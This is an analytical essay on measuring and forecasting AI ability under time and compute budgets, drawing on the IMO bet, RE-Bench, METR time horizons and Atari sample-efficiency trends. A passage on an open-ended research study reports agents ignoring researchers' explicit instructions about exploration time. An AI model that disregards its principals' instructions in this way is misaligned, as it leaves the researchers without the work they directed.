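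### The forecasts for olympiad gold

In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating how AI progress would unfold. They looked for a disagreement that events could settle within a few years, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, under the contest's time limits, at under 8%, and gave Yudkowsky's estimate as over 16%.

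They staked credibility instead of money. Whoever gave the higher probability to what happened would gain

credit = log₂(winner's probability / loser's probability)

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit, which doubles the weight his views should get relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, which raises his relative weight by about 10%. Christiano added that smaller changes would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

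Christiano had first guessed that gold was well over five years away. He came to think it was more likely after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, because a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and some kinds of problem suit machines. He thought a theorem prover that could do geometry, some types of algebra and the easiest problem of each day would win gold in 10–20% of years. But he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that don't fit a standard method.

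The time limit also affects which problems suit machines. A commenter on the post, who had served on another olympiad's jury, explained that the IMO jury doesn't worry about a brute-force solution if it would take good contestants more than a few hours. Contestants don't have time for such a solution, but a fast program could finish the same calculation well within the session.

### Rules for a fair attempt

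Christiano later wrote detailed conditions for settling the bet, which appear on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*:

- The system gets four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It submits one proof per problem, though it may write many and choose its favorite.
- Only complete solutions count.
- The developers choose the software, its settings and the computers before the contest, and don't adjust the system after seeing the problems.
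- They can't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but the system can divide its computing power among a hundred approaches.

The last rule limits a company's computers to nine hours of work but doesn't limit how many computers it has, so a company with ten times as many computers could try ten times as many approaches. Christiano also allowed a hundred companies to make separate attempts, and a single success was enough to settle the bet.

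Christiano also considered how to treat a developer who reports a time for each problem instead of each session. If a system solves one problem almost immediately, that leaves four and a half hours for the other two, or 2.25 hours each. He would accept a solution to one of them that took two hours but not one that took three, unless the system had its own rule for dividing the time. Without this limit, a system could spend the whole session on each problem and get up to three times as long as a contestant.

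Yudkowsky's original wording was looser. The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for an AI olympiad, required developers to release their system publicly before the contest, and he objected to that rule. As quoted in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. That could include a system built in autumn and tested on the July problems. Christiano said he would have given this version about 10%.

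### From three days to four and a half hours

Google DeepMind came close in 2024 with two specialised systems. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. According to DeepMind, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days to solve the others.

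Three days is 16 times as long as a whole session and 48 times as long as one problem's equal share of it. If the work divided perfectly among machines, 48 times as many would bring a three-day solution down to an hour and a half. But AlphaProof also trained on variations of each problem while trying to solve it, and later rounds of that training built on earlier ones, so more machines can't shorten it as easily.

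The time limit did not affect the gold forecasts that year, because four solutions earned only silver even with three days. It did affect the silver result, because only the problem solved within minutes clearly met the contestants' limit.

A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points with language models that wrote ordinary proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools, and that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also worked within the contest time, and IMO graders marked its answers. Both systems solved five problems completely, and 35 was the cutoff for gold.

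In 2022 traders priced the Manifold market at between 40% and 58%, and by around the start of 2025 it was above 80%. Shortly before the announcements, however, prediction markets gave gold by the end of 2025 less than a 20% chance, according to The Decoder. The fall may have been a reaction to an independent test in which publicly available models did not reach gold level on the new problems. After OpenAI's announcement, the Manifold price jumped to 93%.

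Based on the published facts, the 2025 results met Christiano's conditions, so Yudkowsky made the better forecast. This is weak evidence that 16% was the right probability, since a forecast of 60% would have been better than both. Christiano had also given a probability of under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Neither 2025 system solved it, and Christiano had written in advance that gold without the hardest problem would change his views less.

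### What the session limit leaves out

OpenAI's model used substantial computation during the test, but OpenAI didn't publish how much, or how many approaches the model tried at once. Both can change the result a great deal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes an independent test in which the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models tested. It completely solved one of the easier problems and earned partial credit on others, although the testers used the best of four attempts. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* discusses other researchers who reported solving five problems with the same model by adding steps around it. One critic there complained that the researchers had described those steps only in outline.

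In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), reported perfect scores of 42 for their AI models on the maths Olympiad problems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) contrasts this with the 35 points of the year before. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit, which it doesn't specify. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

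| Year | System | Result | Time allowed or used | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 problems | Minutes to three days per problem | Mathematicians |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | Set limit, length not given | IMO graders |
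| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 of 42 | Token limit, no clock | Three AI models, plus human experts |

Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that staff could not choose among several solutions that RedNote's model produced. This rule enforces the distinction Christiano wanted between a system selecting its own answer and people selecting it afterwards. The two companies haven't published enough detail for outsiders to compare how much computation their systems used or how many attempts they made.

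In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reports that the model wrote four independent solutions to each problem. Three AI judges accepted all 24, so choosing the best attempt could not have improved the score. Anthropic had designated the first solution to each problem in advance, and human experts then gave those solutions full marks.

Anthropic capped each solution at 256,000 tokens instead of setting a time limit. At 16 tokens a second, a model would reach that cap in just under four and a half hours, and three copies could work on a session's three problems at once. Opus 5 could therefore plausibly have met the contest's time limit, but the token cap alone doesn't establish that it did. One of the 24 solutions also needed a second try, at a lower reasoning setting, because the model ran out of tokens on the first.

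Other 2026 results are harder to compare. Deedy Das, a technology investor, said that four more models had scored 42 in his own test. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents graded those answers, whereas the IMO's organisers graded the two Chinese entries. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, examined how cheaply a model could win gold. The best value was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 30 points, one above the 2026 cutoff, for about 12 cents. Cline found Claude Fable 5 roughly 140 times as expensive, or about $17. With several systems at or near the maximum score, the cost and time of a solution now distinguish them better than the score does.

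### RE-Bench

A contestant who completely solves an olympiad problem can stop, but research engineering usually leaves room for improvement, so extra hours can keep raising the score. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with people on research engineering tasks at equal time budgets.

The benchmark has seven environments, each a machine-learning problem with a starting solution and a way to score improvements:

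- Write a faster program for a calculation on a GPU.
- Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing its result.
- Repair a model whose input layer someone has scrambled.
- Build a language model without certain standard operations, such as division.
- Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run.
- Train a small model to answer questions by reinforcement learning.
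- Write a harness that helps a model solve programming problems.

METR rescales scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. This resembles the human-normalized score for Atari, except that the reference is a particular solution rather than the result of a person with a known learning budget. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 human experts with eight hours each, who made 71 attempts in total.

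METR compared the experts with agents built on leading models of late 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview:

| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts narrowly led |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agents |

The agents started quickly and could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, while experts had to spend part of their first two hours reading unfamiliar code. One agent wrote a faster GPU program than any of the nine experts who attempted that problem. The unchanged starting solution scores 0, so someone who has understood the problem but not yet improved the code also scores 0. This makes the agents' fourfold lead look larger than it might on another scale.

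People then made better use of additional time. They could learn from a failed experiment and change their approach, while the agents tended to level off. Whether agents or experts did better in METR's result therefore depends on the time budget. The models are also two years old, so the number of hours at which experts overtook them is not an estimate for current agents.

### Many short attempts instead of one long one

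METR could divide an agent's time budget, such as 32 hours, into separate attempts, each starting from the original code, and keep the best result. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, reports that this significantly improved the agents' relative performance, though not to the level of the top human experts.

If an attempt of *t* hours succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), a budget of *T* hours allows *T*/*t* attempts. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

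1 − (1 − *p*(*t*))^(*T*/*t*)

Suppose an agent levels off, so that quadrupling the length of an attempt from two hours to eight raises its chance of success only from 20% to 30%:

| Length of one attempt | Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 8 hours in total | With 32 hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 56% (16 attempts) | 96% (64 attempts) |
| 2 hours | 20% | 59% (4 attempts) | 97% (16 attempts) |
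| 8 hours | 30% | 30% (1 attempt) | 76% (4 attempts) |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how the same agent can nearly double its chance of success in eight hours by starting over every two hours. A person who needs three hours just to understand the problem would gain nothing from this, because each attempt would end too soon.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If a model misunderstands a problem in the same way every time, all 64 attempts can fail. On graded tasks like those in RE-Bench, the benefit of repeated attempts also depends on how much the scores vary. An agent that scores 0.3 every time still has 0.3 after taking the best of 64 attempts, while one that sometimes scores 0.1 and sometimes 0.8 benefits a lot.

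Splitting also requires a reliable way to pick the best attempt. RE-Bench has a scoring program, so the choice is easy. An olympiad contestant can't have several drafts marked before submitting one, which is why Christiano required the system to choose for itself. On an open-ended research project, judging which of 64 drafts is correct could take longer than writing them.

Splitting the budget also affects RE-Bench's human results. METR's 32-hour human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, not one expert's work over 32 hours. An expert who kept going could build on the first day's work, so humans might have had a larger lead at 32 hours with continuous attempts. But taking the best result from four experts gives the human side the benefit of whichever one had the best idea.

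The total can also exceed elapsed time, because copies of an agent can make their attempts in parallel, as copies of Agent57 did when playing. A forecast that gives an AI "eight hours" should specify whether parallel copies share the eight hours or get eight hours each, which would give sixteen copies 128 hours in total.

Copies can also cooperate, which is more like adding people to a team. Anthropic tested this on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program's source code from the finished program and its documentation. A team of five copies of Opus 5 reached 60% about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, but used more tokens. On a web-search benchmark, a team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget, and a team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. Doubling the team saved little more time because some steps can't start until others finish.

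### What newer agents do with long budgets

METR later used RE-Bench to test DeepSeek-V3. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the model performed about as well in eight hours per task as a 24th-percentile expert did in the same time. This result is easier to interpret than a ratio of average scores because both sides have the same time limit and the percentile doesn't depend on where the scoring scale starts.

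Longer budgets clearly help recent agents on some tasks. On ProgramBench, Opus 5 worked through five episodes, with up to a million tokens for each. Its average score on the hidden tests rose from 83% after the first episode to 93% after the fifth, and Opus 4.8's rose from 80% to 90%. Unlike in the split attempts on RE-Bench, both agents could continue from the code they had already written. They could also compare their program's behavior with that of the original program.

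Open-ended research has been much harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional GPU credit and full web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result.

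The agents completed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours (7% of the available time) and never fundamentally changed their approach again. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings. None of their own reviews recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision.

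Each agent still finished with hours left and more than half of its model credit unspent, even though Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged the agents, who could check their spending at any time, to use the remaining money. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers with a different harness, and it showed nearly all the same problems.

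A failure is harder to interpret when the agent leaves part of its budget unused. The experiment shows what these agents did when allowed six days, but not what they would have achieved with six full days of productive work. A developer might improve the result by making an agent continue, as Anthropic did with successive episodes on ProgramBench. But Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor judgment, and spending another $1,500 on adding caveats would not fix a bad paper.

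The study also doesn't compare people and agents over equal time. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so an expert with only six days might also have failed. The authors knew they were reviewing papers written by an AI and may have preferred their own approach. With just two papers, the study is good evidence of how agents waste a long time budget, but it can't establish how much time they would need to match a researcher.

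Even a successful agent may stop early. Jiang and colleagues tested agents on eight building-engineering projects that engineers had already completed, such as calibrating a model of a building's energy use. The agents averaged 78 out of 100 in about nine minutes. The engineers averaged 84 and reported between 8 and 160 hours of work. If both were limited to nine minutes, the agents would very likely score higher, but the engineers lead by six points when they can use the hours they reported.

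That six-point lead may overstate the engineers' advantage, because they had supplied the tasks and the researchers checked each scoring rubric against the engineer's own solution. The agents depended heavily on clear instructions. They averaged 27 with the engineers' initial requests and 75 with structured descriptions. The nine minutes don't include the time people spent preparing those descriptions.

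### Ngo's definition of t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, proposed describing general AI in terms of a time budget. A system is a *t*-AGI if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at most things they can do in a minute, such as answering questions about a short text. A one-month AGI would also have to beat them at projects like writing a large piece of software.

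Forecasting by time budget replaces a single date for AGI with a series of milestones, using the budget as a measure of difficulty. People can do only fairly simple tasks in a minute, but in a month they can learn a field, run experiments and correct their mistakes. A forecaster could consistently expect a one-hour AGI soon and a one-month AGI much later.

These mathematics and engineering results provide only limited evidence about *t*-AGI. An olympiad gold shows that a system can match very strong contestants at one kind of task within four and a half hours, but a *t*-AGI must beat most experts at most kinds of cognitive task. DeepSeek-V3's result on RE-Bench counts against its being an eight-hour AGI, because it beat only about a quarter of experts on those tasks.

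Ngo's definition limits the experts' time but not the AI's, which matters a lot for slow systems. GPT-6 Astra needed about 24 hours of real time to complete two hours of play in Portal. It might beat people at a two-hour task if it has unlimited time, but lose if it also has to finish in two hours. The building-engineering agents, in contrast, finish far sooner than the experts but don't improve their results in the remaining hours.

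A system can also be ahead of people at a long budget and behind them at a short one, as when untrained Atari agents catch up through practice. A list of *t*-AGI milestones is most useful if systems reach the short ones first. Language models have broadly done so, but the definition does not guarantee it.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, like *t*-AGI, expresses AI ability as a length of human time. METR records how long people with relevant expertise take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its estimated success rate is 50%.

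To estimate it, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. If a task takes people time *t* and the agent's horizon is *h*, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 1. The agent then succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people three hours and 20% of tasks that take them 48 hours. Someone who needs an agent to be right four times out of five should therefore treat it as having a three-hour horizon, not a 12-hour one.

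Time horizons have grown quickly. DeepSeek-V3 had a horizon of about 30 minutes, and *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* gives about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 and 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues cite evaluations from early 2026 that put the best agents at about 12 hours.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes humans, and doesn't hold the agent to the same time limit. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent worked for 12 hours, or that it would match a person who had 12 hours. An agent might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes or take a whole day, and its horizon would be the same. In the o3 evaluation, agents could use up to two million tokens per task. METR had originally set that limit high enough not to hold agents back, since earlier agents stopped improving well before reaching it.

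DeepSeek-V3 had a time horizon of half an hour, yet it outperformed about a quarter of experts when both had eight hours on RE-Bench. These results are compatible because the time horizon is based on whether each attempt succeeds or fails, on tasks that mostly have a definite goal, while RE-Bench ranks partial progress on problems with room for improvement. An agent can therefore make more progress than some experts in eight hours without being able to finish many eight-hour tasks.

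To turn a horizon into a time-limited target, a forecaster would need to know how long the agent takes and how much retrying helps. Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon takes one hour per attempt at a 12-hour task, so it could make 12 attempts in the time a person needs. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and a reliable test could identify a success, the agent would almost certainly complete the task. But a 50% success rate could also mean that the agent always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, in which case 12 attempts would do no better than one.

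## How a time limit and a score threshold yield different forecasts

All of these cases fit on one kind of chart, with the time budget along the bottom and the score up the side. Let *H*(*t*) be the score of the human reference with a budget of *t*, and *A*(*t*, *d*) the best score any AI can get with that budget at date *d*. The human curve stays put, and the AI curve rises as the technology improves. Forecasters may mean any of three events by "human level":

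- The AI matches the human at a budget *T*, so *A*(*T*, *d*) ≥ *H*(*T*). This is a time-limited target.
- The AI reaches a score *S* with some budget, however large, so *A*(*t*, *d*) ≥ *S* for some *t*. This is a fixed score target.
- The smallest budget with which the AI reaches *S* falls to *T* or below.

### When the dates agree

An AI can stop before its time runs out, so its score *A* never falls as the time budget *t* grows. The smallest budget that reaches *S* is therefore at most *T* exactly when *A*(*T*, *d*) ≥ *S*. If *S* equals *H*(*T*), this is also the condition for meeting the time-limited target, so both events happen on the same day. If *S* is higher than *H*(*T*), the AI usually matches the human at *T* before the smallest budget for *S* falls to *T*.

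AI reaches a given score no later than it reaches that score within *T*. The two dates coincide only if the first AI to reach the score does so within the limit, as happened with olympiad gold, which AI systems first won within the contest's sessions. For Breakout, the dates are six years apart. DQN passed the human tester's 30.5 points in 2015 after 926 hours of play. Among the agents that Schwarzer and colleagues compare, EfficientZero was the first to pass that score in under two hours of play, scoring 414 points in 2021.

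The gap between the two forecasts depends on how much progress comes from extra practice. Dorner (2021) used published training curves to measure this in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. Between 2015 and 2020, the maximum practice any team gave an agent on one Atari game grew from 200 million frames to 90 billion. The best median score over 57 games doubled about every 12 months with no limit on practice, but about every 23 months among agents trained on 200 million frames. At those rates, an eightfold increase in the score takes three years without the limit and almost six with it. Both rates are uncertain because they come from only a few record results.

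### Two ways to cut the chart

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation programs, describe two ways to cut a chart of score against budget. A vertical cut fixes the budget and compares scores, while a horizontal cut fixes the score and compares budgets. They prefer the horizontal cut because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, whereas "twice the score" usually doesn't, since nobody knows in advance how much harder the second half of the points is to get.

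A time-limited target is a vertical cut, but it mostly avoids this objection because it depends only on whether the AI scores above or below the human. The objection does apply when an agent has 71% of the human score and a forecaster concludes that it is 71% of the way to the target.

Hansen and colleagues also describe a way to combine a time limit with a score threshold. They choose a time budget, find the score that a reference program takes about that long to reach, and check whether another program reaches that score within the budget. If the reference is a person instead of a program, this gives a time-limited target. They like this approach because it is easier to choose a sensible budget than a sensible score, but they warn that the target depends on the reference data. On Atari, most of those data come from one tester.

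*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* proposes a different measure, the score divided by the number of training frames. This can be misleading. By this measure BBF, with a mean score of 225% after 400,000 frames, is 34 times as efficient as MEME, with a mean of 3,305% after 200 million. Yet MEME had passed the human reference in 54 of 57 games, and BBF in only 12 of 26.

### Crossing curves

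An AI can be ahead of people at one budget and behind at another if the two curves have different slopes. Suppose people with *t* hours for a research task score

*H*(*t*) = 20 + 15 log₂ *t*

and an AI, *y* years from now, scores

*A*(*t*, *y*) = 40 + 5 log₂ *t* + 10*y*

Each doubling of the time budget adds 15 points to people's scores but only 5 to the AI's. The AI starts higher, though, and its score at every budget rises by 10 points a year.

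| Budget | People | AI now | AI in one year | AI in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 8 hours | 65 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 16 hours | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives log₂ *t* = 2 + *y*, so the curves cross at 2^(2+*y*) hours. The AI keeps up with people for four hours now, eight hours in a year and 16 hours in two years. A steady gain in points therefore makes the budget at which the AI matches people grow exponentially.

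In this invented example, the two kinds of target are also met at different times. The AI can score 65 today if it has 32 hours, so it already meets a fixed score target of 65. People score 65 in eight hours, and the AI needs another year to match them in the same time.

On RE-Bench, the agents are ahead at two hours and the experts are ahead at 32 hours. Atari agents that start untrained show the reverse, because people do well within minutes and the agents catch up later. As these agents improve, they catch up at shorter time budgets. A forecaster who sees an AI match people at two hours should expect it to be ahead at 20 minutes if the task is like RE-Bench, and behind if it is like Atari.

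### The halving rule

A horizontal cut lends itself to extrapolation. Suppose an AI needs *t*₀ of practice to reach a score at date *d*₀, and the practice needed halves every *h* months. After *m* months it needs *t*₀ × 2^(−*m*/*h*). Setting this equal to the budget *T* and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *h* × log₂(*t*₀/*T*)

The logarithm is the number of halvings still to go. If the practice needed fell from *t*₀ to *t*₁ over *k* months, the same formula gives the halving time:

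*h* = *k* / log₂(*t*₀/*t*₁)

An error in *h* matters much more than an error in *t*₀ when the target is far away. If *t*₀ is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one halving time, *h*. If *h* is wrong by one month and ten halvings remain, the date moves by ten months.

The rule also assumes that *S* stays the same. Shortening a target from two hours to 20 minutes would add about two and a half halvings, but people also score lower after 20 minutes, so the new target needs fewer extra halvings than that.

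### A forecast for all 57 Atari games

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human reference in every game in March 2020, and MEME needed 390 million in September 2022. That is a 200-fold reduction, or 7.64 halvings, in 30 months:

*h* = 30 / 7.64 ≈ 3.9 months

MEME needed 975 times the Atari 100k budget of 400,000 frames. To fit that budget, the number of frames required must halve another 9.93 times. At 3.9 months per halving, this takes about 39 months, so around December 2025 an agent should have reached human level in all 57 games with two hours of practice per game.

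Published results fall far short of this. Even among the 26 easier games of Atari 100k, which allow two hours of practice, there are 11 in which all 14 agents compared earlier scored below the human reference. EfficientZero and the full-strength BBF, whose scores Schwarzer and colleagues list, pass it in three of those 11 between them. In Private Eye, one of the remaining eight, no agent in their table scored more than 100 points, while the human tester scored 69,571. In the newest work on the hardest games, Lintunen and Machado still allow 500 times as much practice.

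The halving time of 3.9 months was the weak part of the forecast. Kapturowski and colleagues also report how much practice MEME saved in individual games, and Dorner estimated halving times from many more papers. Each forecast in the table starts from MEME's 390 million frames, and only the halving time differs.

| Basis for the halving time | Halving time | Forecast for 400,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
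| Skiing, 721-fold saving | 3.2 months | Spring 2025 |
| Slowest game of each agent, 200-fold saving | 3.9 months | December 2025 |
| Median game, 35-fold saving | 5.8 months | Mid-2027 |
| Road Runner, 9-fold saving | 9.5 months | Mid-2030 |
| Dorner, practice needed to match DQN | 11 months | Late 2031 |
| Dorner, practice needed to match C51, a 2017 agent | 18 months | Mid-2037 |

Dorner's estimates are for the median over 57 games, so they are probably too early for a target that includes the hardest game. Small changes to the test matter much less. When the game randomly repeated MEME's actions, MEME needed 505 million frames, and using that number moves the December 2025 forecast by only about three and a half months.

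### What two points leave out

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit doesn't show how unreliable the line is. Agent57 and MEME are also both record results, and Dorner points out that fitting only the records can produce fast doubling times despite long periods of stagnation. Dorner instead treats every publication as a new reading of the current record. No result for all 57 games with less practice than MEME's has turned up since 2022. Counting those four years as years without progress gives 7.64 halvings in 79 months, or one about every ten months. Extrapolating at that rate from October 2026 would give a forecast of spring 2035.

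Part of the drop from 78 billion frames was probably a one-time reduction, because Badia and colleagues designed Agent57 to succeed in every game and had little reason to limit practice. Dorner describes a similar case with Rainbow, where other researchers cut the practice needed for median performance on 27 games more than tenfold, mainly by making more updates per step. Retuning the same settings cannot produce the same reduction again.

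The amount of practice also can't keep halving forever. If the December 2025 trend continued, then by about January 2032 an agent would master all 57 games after seeing a single frame. Dorner gives a similar example from a simulated walking task, where the trend would reach a single sample within six and a half years. In games like Private Eye, an untrained agent has to find its first reward by chance, which sets a minimum amount of practice. An agent with knowledge from elsewhere might need less, but it would be a different kind of system from the two that set the trend.

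The halving rule does better with more data and a less demanding target. Dorner found that the practice needed to match DQN's median score halved about every 11 months. DQN used 200 million frames in February 2015, and reaching 400,000 frames takes 8.97 halvings, so the rule predicts a match around April 2023. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues reported that BBF roughly matched DQN with that much practice. The close agreement is partly luck, because they used the interquartile mean over 55 games rather than the median over 57, and EfficientZero had already passed DQN's median on the 26 easier games in 2021. Even so, the forecast was off by at most two years over an eight-year span.

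### Ceilings and floors

A capped score can stop rising while performance is still improving. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent can earn at most 115% on a level, however few actions it uses. *Tycho* (2026) reports that, on the 25 public games, an agent using GPT-5.6 needed only 45.3% as many actions as the human baseline and matched or beat the best recorded human attempt in 22 games. Many comparisons between versions of the agent were ties because both versions had the same capped score. For such cases, Hansen and colleagues recommend a horizontal cut, which fixes a final score and compares how long each system takes to reach it. This method also works for the olympiad, now that several systems have scored 42 out of 42.

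Progress can also barely show in a score near zero. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tests WARC, an agent that learns a model of each ARC-AGI-3 game as it plays. In six games, WARC's rate of clearing the first level was 40 to 100 percentage points higher than that of a version with a frozen model. But its official score over all the games was only 0.31 points out of 100 higher than that of its exploration method alone. The comparisons use different baselines, but they suggest that an early improvement can add little to the score when the formula squares efficiency and gives later levels more weight.

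A score threshold also causes problems when agents score poorly. If no agent reaches the human score in Private Eye within 100,000 steps, researchers know only that the practice needed is more than that. They can't use "more than 100,000" to estimate how quickly the practice needed is halving. To get a number, they have to let the agent continue, as Kapturowski and colleagues did by training MEME for a billion frames.

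Sometimes only some of the runs succeed. Hansen and colleagues handle this by imagining that the program restarts after each failure. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the expected practice is

*t*(success) + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *t*(failure)

If one run in five reaches the human score after two hours and the other four each fail after two hours, the expected practice per success is 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 hours, while counting only the best run would give a figure of two hours.

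### The choice of budget

Which method looks best can depend on the budget. Schwarzer and colleagues trained three agents for a million steps, ten times the usual Atari 100k allowance. SR-SPR led its simpler predecessor, SPR, early on, but its lead faded by the end. BBF stayed ahead of both. A forecaster who uses a ranking at two hours to predict which method will do best at 20 hours could therefore pick the wrong one.

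The budget also influences which tasks researchers include. In Dorner's comparison of practice and performance, the results below 10 million frames cover 26 games and the rest cover all 57. Part of the apparent improvement at short budgets could come from leaving out the harder games. Researchers have no reason to leave them out when the target is a fixed score with no time limit, but then an agent that needs 41 years of play counts the same as one that needs two hours.

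### The human curve

A time-limited target requires the human score at that time limit, but often nobody has measured that score. The usual Atari reference, which Lu and colleagues still used in 2026, gives human scores only after about two hours of practice, not after 20 or 30 minutes or after 100 hours.

Papers can make this reference sound better matched than it is. Zhang and colleagues used one human tester, whose practice time only roughly matched the agent's, but they write that "human players" got to know each game "under identical constraints" to the agent.

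ARC-AGI-3 has many more players, but its data also have gaps. *Tycho* found 10 to 54 usable human recordings per public game and no reliable way to follow one person across games. Researchers can therefore rank an agent among the people who played a particular game, but not against individual people over the whole set.

A question with a fixed score target is easier to settle because it can state a number instead of relying on a human performance curve. The human data matter again once someone describes that number as human level.

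### One score for many games

The choice of summary statistic can reverse a comparison at the same budget. Schwarzer and colleagues give these results for two hours of practice on 26 games:

| Statistic | EfficientZero | BBF | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 194.5% | 224.7% | BBF |
| Median | 111.6% | 91.7% | EfficientZero |
| Interquartile mean | 102.0% | 104.5% | BBF |
| Average shortfall from human level | 37.1 points | 34.4 points | BBF |
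| Games above human | 14 | 12 | EfficientZero |

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) then reported a higher mean, 242.8%, and a higher median, 128.6%. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described it as the state of the art.

Fixed score targets that cover more than one task also depend on the choice of statistic. The choice matters more under a time limit because scores vary more across tasks when the budget is short. After two hours, BBF scores about 13 times the human score in Breakout and almost nothing in Private Eye. After a billion frames, MEME is above the human reference in every game, so any of the usual statistics would lead a forecaster to conclude that it has reached human level.

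### Tests that nobody runs

A platform can settle a question only after someone runs a suitable test and publishes the result. If the chance of this is *q* in each year after the capability arrives, the median wait is

log(0.5) / log(1 − *q*) years

At *q* = 20%, the wait is 3.1 years, so a forecaster who is exactly right about the technology could still be three years early. The median forecast date for learning Montezuma's Revenge in 30 minutes has moved later, which may partly reflect such a wait.

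A fixed score target is more likely to be met by accident, because a published high score can count no matter how much practice time it took. A 30-minute target requires a result from 30 minutes of practice or less, and few researchers use that time budget.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. An expert checked 100 of the paper's automatically generated questions and judged that three should be annulled. For two of these, the accepted sources didn't publish the required data. A question about when an AI will first do something can avoid annulment by staying open for years, but forecasters then learn no more from it than from an annulled one.

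### What a time-limited question must specify

Each of these items would have prevented a problem in one of the cases:

- The clock, which could be game time, real time, actions or computation. Barnett's market on new types of video game allows "a subjective hour", which could mean several of these.
- What counts towards the limit. The question on weakly general AI has no rule for loading saved positions.
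- What the AI may learn beforehand. The survey question on 20 minutes of Atari rules out game-specific knowledge but doesn't mention practice on other Atari games.
- How much practice the human has had. The same survey question says only "novices".
- The required performance. The archived Metaculus questions on Montezuma's Revenge use "competency" and "learn to play" without a definition.
- The list of tasks and the statistic that combines them. "All Atari games" led one reviewer to judge the target probably met by Agent57 and another to mark it unmet three years later.
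- How many attempts the AI gets, and whether one success is enough. Agent57's results count its best average at any point in training.
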